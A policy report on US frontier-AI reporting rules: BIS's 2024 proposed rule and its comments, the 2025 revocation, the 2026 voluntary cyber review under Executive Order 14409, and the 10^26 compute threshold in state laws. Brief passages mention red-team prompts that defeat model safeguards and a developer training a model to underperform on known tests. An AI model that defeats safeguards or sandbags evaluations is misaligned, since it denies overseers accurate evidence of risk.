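| Future of Life Institute | Quarterly, with notice of unexpected capabilities within a week |
| Encode Justice | Quarterly, with extra requests around training runs and releases |

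BIS could have satisfied several of these commenters by requiring routine reports twice a year and prompt notice of any unplanned training run. Companies would have filed half as many routine reports, and BIS would have heard sooner about the runs it was most likely to miss.

### Whether the government could keep the reports safe

Commenters who disagreed on many other points agreed that ordinary email was a poor way to send BIS information about advanced AI. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information and asked BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict controls on access and copying. It also criticized the common practice of emailing an encrypted file and then sending the password in another email, since anyone who broke into the inbox could find both.

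The strongest supporters of reporting had similar concerns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the rule "thoughtfully limited in scope" in *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). It recommended that BIS publish an encryption key for its reporting address so that only authorized staff could read what companies sent. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform.

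The trade associations also asked BIS to make clear that the reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The reports were probably exempt already, because the act excludes confidential business information and information protected by certain other statutes, probably including section 705(d). BIS would therefore have given up little by stating the exemption in the rule.

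CCIA and SIIA asked BIS to collect only what it needed, because legal protection does not prevent spying and the surest way to limit the damage from a theft is to hold less information. MIRI warned against using secrecy to justify inadequate oversight. It proposed three levels of protection, with the strictest for cybersecurity details, the locations of model weights, and algorithms that could help others build powerful AI. Results of dangerous-capability tests would go in the middle level, so that BIS could share them with the AI Safety Institute without publishing them.

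Some proposals for better oversight would have made a breach more harmful. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw inputs and outputs of red-team tests because averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result. That concern is sensible, especially for biological weapons, but the raw data could include prompts that had defeated a model's safeguards and the dangerous answers they produced. Chaudhry also proposed that companies unable to share the raw data report the range and distribution of their results, which would have given BIS much of the same information with less risk.

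### Open models, universities and smaller firms

Firms and groups that develop AI openly raised different concerns from the large developers. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, described an American programmer who contributes in their spare time to a large open-source AI project that later crosses the threshold. The programmer might not know who started the project, where that person lives or what the other contributors plan to do. Mozilla asked what the programmer would have to report, and when an idea counts as "planned" if nobody has the money to carry it out.

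The Center for Data Innovation added that questions about who owns and possesses a model's weights suit a company better than an informal international project. It feared contributors would leave if they faced legal duties they could not handle.

The rule would have applied to a person "conducting" a training run or planning to. That most naturally means whoever controls the run, so a volunteer who fixed a few lines of code would probably not have had to report. But the Federal Register text defines a company to include "any group of persons who are organized in some manner", and the rule could also have covered individuals. A group of volunteers who pooled their computers for a very large run might have had to report, and the rule did not specify which of them should do so.

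The problem was largely theoretical in 2024, because few volunteer projects could have paid for a training run at the threshold and the best-known open models near that scale came from large companies such as Meta. A company that had released its weights could have answered the ownership question by explaining that anyone could download them. Still, BIS could have removed the worry by stating that the reporting duty applied only to whoever controlled the training run.

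BIS expressly included academic institutions in its definition of a company, but it expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to exceed the thresholds. SIIA worried about start-ups, but a start-up that could pay for a training run above the thresholds could probably afford to report it.

The lower biological threshold was more likely to affect academic laboratories. Encode Justice thought the word "primarily" could produce perverse results. A model whose training data was 60% biological would face the lower threshold, but one trained on twice as much data, 40% of it biological, might not, even though it would have learned from a third more biological data. Encode Justice suggested setting either an exact percentage or a fixed amount of biological data, and acknowledged that both had drawbacks.

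### Which way to move the threshold

To limit the number of companies covered as computing got cheaper, BIS relied on the Commerce Secretary's duty to update the technical conditions. Mozilla wanted a firmer promise and asked BIS to review the thresholds at least every six months, so that the rule would stay focused on the most advanced models and not gradually cover smaller developers.

Encode Justice also wanted two reviews a year, and MIRI wanted regular ones, but both were concerned that models below the threshold would become dangerous. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over two years, that is three halvings. To keep covering models of the same ability, BIS would have had to lower the threshold to

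10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

To keep up with the largest training runs, as Mozilla's approach implied, BIS would have had to raise the threshold fourfold a year, which over the same two years comes to

10^26 × 4^2 = 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

The second figure is 128 times the first. Agreeing to review the threshold every six months would have resolved very little of the disagreement, because the commenters wanted to use it for different purposes.

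Changing the compute threshold would also have been slower than some supporters expected. Encode Justice praised the rule as "nimble" because BIS could change both its questions and the technical conditions. BIS could have changed the questions easily, since it planned to send them separately from the regulation. But the 10^26 threshold was in the proposed regulation itself, so to change it BIS would ordinarily have had to publish an amendment and take comments for at least 30 days.

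### Commenters who wanted more

The Center for AI Policy warned that a company could file complete reports and still release a model without enough testing. It wanted mandatory safety measures or clearer legal liability, and urged Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. Other supporters focused on improving the reports.

METR asked BIS to write the order's four red-team topics into the regulation. BIS wanted to know what companies had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety", because a higher score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons means the model is more dangerous. For biology, it recommended that BIS ask for results from studies that compare how well people plan a weapon with and without a model's help.

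The quality of red-team results depends partly on who does the testing. For example, a finding that a model could not help make a virus is stronger evidence if it comes from experienced virologists. Chaudhry proposed that companies give BIS anonymous profiles of their testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the company.

MIRI wanted BIS to add computing clusters to its list of follow-up topics. BIS would then have asked owners how much of each cluster's work was AI training, who their large customers were, and how they would shut the machines down in an emergency. MIRI cited a fire at a French data center where cutting off the electricity took three hours. Chaudhry went further, proposing a national registry of large collections of AI chips, with reports from chip makers on big sales and, eventually, checks built into the chips themselves. These proposals would have given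 BIS more ways to catch a company that failed to report, but they would have put far more work on cloud companies than BIS's proposed rule.

Several commenters wanted employees to be able to contact BIS directly. Chaudhry argued that staff would often be the first to notice a dangerous ability, and that some might disagree with what their employer reported. In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a voluntary channel for outside evaluators as well as employees. Palisade Research also suggested that BIS interview employees from several teams every quarter, and require companies to confirm that their secrecy agreements would not stop anyone from using the channel.

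A reporting channel for employees would have helped with one of the rule's main weaknesses, its reliance on companies' own accounts. BIS could probably have set up an anonymous channel without new legislation. Protecting employees from retaliation would have been harder, because section 705 lets the government collect information but does not mention employment. Palisade Research argued that an anonymous channel would be valuable even if BIS could not protect the people who used it.

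## The revocation of January 2025 and what followed federally

Donald Trump promised to cancel the 2023 order at a campaign event in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after President Biden signed it. The Republican Party's July 2024 platform repeated the promise. It called the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", and instead supported AI development rooted in free speech and "Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention reporting, compute thresholds or the Defense Production Act.

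### Which order revoked it

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, as he had promised. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancels dozens of presidential actions. Section 2(ggg) lists the 2023 order.

Section 5 of Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed three days later, describes the 2023 order as already revoked and tells officials to review what agencies had done under it. People often credit the revocation to this later order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The mistake is easy to make because the opening section says the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but none of the later sections revokes anything.

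President Trump has attributed the revocation of the 2023 order to two different orders. In March 2025 he notified the Speaker of the House, in a White House letter that the House printed, that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it. In December 2025 he instead credited Executive Order 14179 in an order about state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The letter is correct, because it matches the operative text of both January orders.

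The president's instruction to collect reports ended on 20 January 2025, before the review under Executive Order 14179 began. That order did not revoke the instruction, and the reporting duty did not depend on the review's outcome.

### The reasons and the criticism

Executive Order 14148 gives no AI-related reason for revoking the 2023 order. Its statement of purpose cites "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and then discusses diversity programs, immigration and climate policy. The omission had no legal consequence, since a president can revoke an order without explaining why.

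Executive Order 14179 comes closer to an explanation. It describes existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The complaint about bias presumably refers to the 2023 order's passages on discrimination and civil rights. It has little to do with requiring companies to report who holds a model's weights.

The administration gave a better reason in July 2025, in the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. The plan said the 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This claim is about what the reporting might have led to, and Mehra similarly suspected that officials would use the answers to design regulations. It is easier to defend than a claim that the reporting was already onerous, because BIS estimated that the quarterly rule would take each company about 333 hours a year.

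The revocation's main weakness was its timing. President Trump cancelled the order first and asked for a review afterward, so nobody had to decide whether the questions about protecting model weights from theft were worth keeping. The government also stopped requiring reports just as developers, starting with xAI, began to cross the 10^26 threshold. Still, there is little public evidence that officials had made good use of the first answers, so it is hard to judge how much the government lost.

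### What the revocation left in place

The revocation ended the president's instruction to Commerce and the interim thresholds that went with it. It did not change section 705 or the delegation that lets BIS conduct surveys. Both January orders contain a standard clause preserving "the authority granted by law" to executive departments. Commerce therefore had the same legal power to question AI developers on 21 January 2025 as it had the year before, though its new leaders had an obvious political reason not to use it.

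The revocation also did not excuse anyone who had willfully refused to answer the January 2024 survey, because the duty to answer came from section 705. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so in theory they could act until 2029, though this administration is very unlikely to.

President Trump ordered two overlapping reviews of what agencies had done under the 2023 order. Executive Order 14148 assigned one to his domestic and economic policy directors, as part of a review of everything done under the actions it revoked. Executive Order 14179 assigned the other to his advisers on science, AI and national security. It required agencies to suspend, change or cancel anything that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed. It specifically required changes to two budget office memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI,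 which the office replaced in April 2025, but it did not mention the survey or the proposed rule.

### The proposed rule, the answers and the cloud proposal

BIS never finalized its proposed quarterly reporting rule, and it does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal. Because a proposed rule is not binding, BIS could stop working on it without formally withdrawing it. On 20 January, President Trump had also told agencies not to issue any new rule until one of his appointees had approved it.

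A later administration would gain little from reviving the 2024 proposal. Proposed rules have no fixed expiry date, but this one took its thresholds from the revoked order. BIS also justified it with evidence, now outdated, that almost no models exceeded 10^26 operations. Commenters in October 2024 could not have discussed the models or testing methods of 2026, so a company could argue in court that it never had a fair chance to comment. A new proposal would be safer and would add only the time needed to write it and 30 days for comments.

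BIS has not announced what it did with the survey answers. The revocation did not require BIS to delete or return them, and section 705 has no procedure for a company to get its answers back. Federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, so BIS probably still has them. The confidentiality rule in section 705(d) and its criminal penalty still apply because Congress enacted them.

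The answers are now much less useful to the government. A company's training plans from early 2024 describe models that it has since released or dropped. Its security arrangements may have changed less, so a thief could still learn something from the answers about them.

The proposal on foreign cloud customers is also unfinished, and BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. BIS could still finalize the identity-check requirement, because President Trump's March 2025 letter left the underlying national emergency in effect.

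### Whether a final rule would have survived

If BIS had finalized the quarterly reporting rule before the change of president, the revocation alone would not have cancelled it. A regulation stays in force until the agency changes it, Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

If BIS had issued the rule in early December 2024 and it had taken effect on 1 January, companies would have sent their first notifications by 15 January, five days before the revocation. The new leaders of BIS would normally have needed another round of public comment to cancel the rule. Unless the new leaders moved very quickly, companies would have had to notify BIS again on 15 April.

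If anyone had sued, BIS would also have had to give the court a reasonable explanation for its decision. In 1983, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for cancelling a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without an adequate explanation. But it is hard to see who could have brought a similar case over AI reporting. The companies would have been glad to stop reporting, and an outside group would have struggled to show that it was harmed by the end of confidential reports that it could not have read.

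The new administration could also have weakened the rule in quicker ways. Companies would have had to send only a short email until BIS sent them questions, so BIS could have limited reporting to that email by no longer sending questions. Executive Order 14179 also told agencies to grant "all available exemptions" wherever they could not cancel a rule immediately.

BIS's treatment of a different AI rule suggests what would have happened if it had finalized its reporting rule. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a rule restricting exports of advanced chips, and of the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would cancel it formally later.

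Finishing the reporting rule could have made it harder for a future president to bring quarterly reporting back. Under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in both houses can cancel a recent regulation if the president agrees, and the agency then cannot issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. A reporting rule issued after the comment period closed in October 2024 would have been recent enough to qualify. Republicans controlled both houses in 2025 and used the law to cancel more than a dozen rules from late in the Biden administration.

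### Ordering the reports again

A president could require AI reporting again through a new executive order, as long as Congress keeps section 705 in force. Commerce sent a survey 88 days after President Biden signed the 2023 order, and it would now have an earlier questionnaire to work from. Commerce could also send a survey without a new order.

A new order would face the same legal doubts as the old one, since no court ever resolved them. Officials would also have to decide whether to keep the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would now cover many more models than in 2024, including some no longer near the frontier. The next president could revoke the new order just as quickly, unless Congress wrote the reporting duty into a statute.

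### Voluntary testing agreements

After the revocation, the federal government's main formal source of information about unreleased models was the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements did not depend on section 4.2(a), so the revocation did not end them. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in July the AI Action Plan assigned it to test leading models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

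The agreements give NIST (of which CAISI is part) access to each company's major new models before and after release. This can produce better evidence than a questionnaire, because government staff can try things that the developer did not think of. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not cover every leading developer or make the test results public. They also apply to finished or nearly finished models, whereas section 4.2(a) covered a company's plans and its computing clusters.

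### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a broader voluntary system when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still praises the administration in its opening section for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor had placed on AI developers. But AI models had become much better at hacking. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the change in approach largely to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can rapidly find vulnerabilities across computer networks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern.

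The president had planned to sign an earlier version two weeks before, but postponed the signing after companies worried about overregulation. That version would have given the government 90 days with a new model, which the final order cut to at most 30. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes White House spokeswoman Liz Huston calling the result a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security.

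The order applies to any "covered frontier model", a category that depends on what a model can do. The government tests the model's cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to be covered.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government and the developer choose together. This early access is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model.

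Under the order's wording, the period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners. News reports often describe it as coming before public release, which could be some time later.

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that although most of the system is voluntary, companies cannot opt out of NSA oversight. This is true in a limited sense. The order directs the NSA and other agencies to develop the benchmarks whether or not companies cooperate, and the NSA could presumably test any model it can buy access to. But the order does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

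The test resembles the performance thresholds that the Center for Data Innovation wanted from BIS in 2024, and it shares their drawback that the government may learn about a model only when training is well advanced. Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer also has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas it could work that out for itself from a count of operations.

The new test, in Executive Order 14409, is also much narrower because it covers only cyber capabilities. These were one of several dangers in the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which is reproduced in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The new test would not cover a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

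Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the order in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection by Rosen and O'Brien, but wanted to fill several of these gaps. Theo Bearman wanted the test to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research. He also thought qualified outside evaluators should be able to test models, because government staff might not keep up with new releases.

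O'Brien was worried about models that companies never intend to release. Developers usually use their most capable models internally first, and may keep some private because they are dangerous or useful for research. The 2023 order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to release it. The 2026 order ties the access period to sharing a model with partners, so it's unclear when, if ever, a purely internal model would be reviewed.

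Staffing is also a problem. A month is a short time to test a model thoroughly, and the order relies on existing appropriations. It expands recruitment of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, but Washington Technology reported that the program had brought in only ten employees when the order was signed.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the result a "de facto"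 licensing system.

The two June actions are legally compatible. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using that section as authority for a licensing system. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law, which include Commerce's power to control exports. Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, not what Americans can use, but an online service is hard to offer to Americans alone. That may be why a restriction on exports led to a complete withdrawal.

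The episode makes the voluntary system look less voluntary, because a company that knows Commerce can take its best model off the market has a strong reason to offer early access when asked. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the new order.

The National Taxpayers Union's complaint about a "backdoor licensing regime" fits the events of June 2026 better than it fit the 2023 order, because this time the government kept models off the market.

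### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary system. On 3 August the White House announced that they had finished, but it did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model were classified, but the framework itself was not.

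The secrecy probably favors large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. A small developer that has not seen the rules cannot easily prepare for them. There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on known tests, but that reason does not apply to the procedure for submitting a model or to the government's legal authority.

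Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued on its behalf that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, without "legal authority of any kind". The claim about legal authority is too strong if the framework is really voluntary, because the government would need a legal basis to block a release but needs little authority to accept a company's offer of access.

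The government's first response to the request was 132 pages long but revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower set of documents. The government then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

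Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. BIS is one of the four agencies covered by the letter. The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total:

- a seven-page framework for covered models, dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority;
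- 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages in this short index run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework. They also show that at least one model counted as covered.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. This is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later or described it imprecisely at the time. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withholding as of 6 November.

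### The 2023 and 2026 arrangements compared

The technology blog Techdirt, which has mocked the new framework, argued that it was "more or less" the plan the Biden administration worked out in 2023 (*Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, 2026). Both are meant to give the government early knowledge of the most powerful models, but they work quite differently.

| Subject | 2023 order | 2026 order and framework |
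|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training (10^23 for mainly biological models), or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, as judged by the NSA director |
| Legal force | Mandatory answers under the Defense Production Act, but no approval needed for release | Voluntary, though Commerce has separately used export controls to stop access to models |
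| Timing | Before, during and after training | Up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with trusted partners |
| What the government receives | Information about training plans, security, weights, red-team results and clusters | Access to the model itself |
| Secrecy | Public thresholds, confidential answers | Classified threshold and benchmarks, unpublished framework, undisclosed partners |

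The 2026 arrangement gives officials better evidence about a finished model's hacking abilities, because they can test it themselves. The 2023 order gave them more warning and a wider view of the industry. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^27 operations and intends to use the model only for its own research. Under the 2023 order, BIS could have required the developer to describe the plan and how it would protect the model from theft before the run began. Under the 2026 order, the government might not learn about the run unless the developer chose to disclose it.

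## The 10^26 figure in state laws

State legislators took up the 10^26 threshold well before President Trump revoked the 2023 order. California Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, less than two weeks after BIS sent its survey. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law repeats the order's wording almost exactly but imposes very different requirements on companies above the threshold.

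### California's vetoed bill

An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it also covered a smaller model if its developer expected it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. This second test would have kept such models covered even if better algorithms reduced the compute they needed. But nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 at the time, so developers would have had to compare their planned models with one that might not exist.

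The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 dropped the performance test and added a cost test. Training a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute levels by regulation, but not the dollar amounts.

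The cost test would gradually have become the one that mattered. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would have bought

10^26 × 100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. Heim and Koessler assumed a low rental price. At higher prices $100 million would buy less computation, so the 10^26 figure might at first have determined whether the bill covered some models. Within a few years, though, a developer could have used several times that much computation and still been outside the bill.

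SB 1047 also borrowed the order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second. Companies running clusters that large would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills, calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial parts. The later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave it out.

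Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, and a crude threshold is easier to accept when crossing it has lighter consequences.

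### SB 53 and cumulative training

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". The 2023 order used the same words. SB 53 also counts the computing power that the developer uses after the original training run for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", while the order left open whether this counted.

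Suppose a company trains a model in three stages over a year:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, January to April | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, June | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Further training for a new version, October | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

BIS's proposed rule applied its threshold to each training run. If the three stages are separate runs, none of them exceeds 10^26 operations, and the company would never have to notify BIS. SB 53 adds together the operations used in all the stages, so the model becomes a frontier model in October. The company must publish a report on the new version no later than its release.

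The company could have come under SB 53 earlier. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company had planned all three stages in January, it was a frontier developer from the start.

The same definition covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A small firm that does a little fine-tuning on another company's large model is therefore not a frontier developer, although the federal order's wording could have covered it. The disadvantage, which BIS's proposed rule shared, is that two companies can jointly take a model past the threshold without either being covered.

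SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a report when they release a frontier model, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

### New York, Illinois and the other bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This was a rare attempt to regulate distillation, which the federal texts had not covered.

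Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which amended it in 2026. The amended act keeps the 10^26 figure but follows California's definitions much more closely, and it replaces the $100 million cost test with a $500 million revenue test. A company can therefore no longer fall outside the law just because computing gets cheaper.

CSIS groups Illinois SB 315 and Massachusetts S. 2630 with the California and New York laws, and traces the compute thresholds common in American bills to the 2023 order. The Illinois and Massachusetts bills probably both use the 10^26 figure. Michigan's HB 4668 uses a developer's spending on training instead of a count of operations.

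| Bill | Compute level | Later fine-tuning added? | Cost or revenue test | Main duties | Who may change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | No, but a fine-tuned copy could count separately from 3 × 10^25 | Over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, outside audits, incident reports | A state agency, from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
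| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heaviest duties | Published safety framework and model reports, incident reports | The legislature | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Yes | Over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | The legislature | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
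| Illinois SB 315 | Probably 10^26 | Probably | Probably revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports, outside audits | Probably the legislature | Enacted 2026 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | None | Not applicable | $100 million a year on training, including a model costing at least $5 million | Published safety protocol, outside audits | Not applicable | Not close to approval in June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Probably 10^26 | Unclear | Unclear | Published safety framework, disclosure of any outside evaluation | Unclear | At an early stage in June 2026 |

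These states differ mainly on outside evaluation. According to CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to make developers hire an outside evaluator and then removed that requirement, and New York's legislators removed a similar one from the RAISE Act. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, whereas Illinois made outside audits compulsory.

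### What crossing the threshold now means

The 2023 order had companies above the threshold of 10^26 operations answer questions from BIS in confidence. SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased model weights. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

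Some information still goes to the government in confidence. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers in California must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, which makes them the closest remaining equivalent to BIS's quarterly reports.

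California gets much less warning than BIS would have had, because SB 53 does not require companies to announce training runs in advance or report their computing clusters. A company's published framework may describe how it decides whether a model is safe to release, but not its plans to start training a much larger one.

Outsiders can check the framework a company publishes under SB 53 against what the company does. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which several commenters had wanted from BIS. Its maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, a hundred times the maximum fine under section 705, though nobody can go to prison for breaking its publication rules.

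The power to change the number has also moved from executive officials to legislators. The 2023 order required Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, and SB 1047 would have given a similar job to a state agency. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. This protects companies from sudden changes, but the figure stays the same until legislators amend it.

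### Why the figure lasted

Copying from the 2023 order is the best-documented explanation for the figure's appearance in state laws. SB 53 describes its threshold in the same 14 words as the order, including the unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations", so it is very unlikely that the drafters worked independently. SB 1047 also reproduced the order's test for computing clusters. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act then brought it closer to California's text.

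Federal drafters have in turn copied from state laws. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the office of Rep. Obernolte, includes "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident", "frontier AI framework" and "large frontier developer" among its defined terms, and all four appear in SB 53. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has said that the levels of harm in his company's draft bill came directly from California law.

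But copying does not explain why so many people were content with the number. Legislators' public statements explain only a little, because they mostly concern which companies the laws should reach. Wiener, for example, assured start-ups that SB 1047 applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. That is a reason to set a high threshold, but it would equally support 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26.

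Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy after his veto, and a group of experts published it in June 2025. The report gives some support to the use of compute thresholds. It found training compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes, as SB 53 does by adding a revenue test. Wiener presented his expanded bill as following the report's recommendations, so its influence on the law as a whole is well documented. There is less evidence that it influenced the choice of 10^26, since the report did not establish that models become dangerous at that figure.

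There is also some documentary evidence that ease of compliance was a reason for using 10^26. Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether they are simple to apply, whether developers can determine before training if they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. The 10^26 threshold does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders often have to guess at a model's training compute. Any other round number of operations would be equally easy to apply.

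Companies had little reason to fight over the figure once the duties were light. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. It also pointed out that the law would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did. CSIS likewise found that state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed.

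The revenue test probably helped too, though no legislator seems to have given this as a reason. If the laws used only a compute threshold, falling prices would bring more and more small companies under the full set of duties, and those companies would press for a higher figure. Under SB 53, such companies face only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million, so raising the figure is less urgent, even though developers now cross it much more often than in 2023.

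Some critics would go further and make the company the main test. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for applying frontier regulation based on a developer's characteristics, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or computing. This would cover a company's internal work as well as individual models, and would avoid disputes about which training stages to count. But a compute threshold has the advantage of excluding companies that spend heavily on AI without training a large model. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal paper on compute thresholds in different jurisdictions, lists other possible measures, including test scores, numbers of users and how people use a model.

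### Federal attempts to override state law

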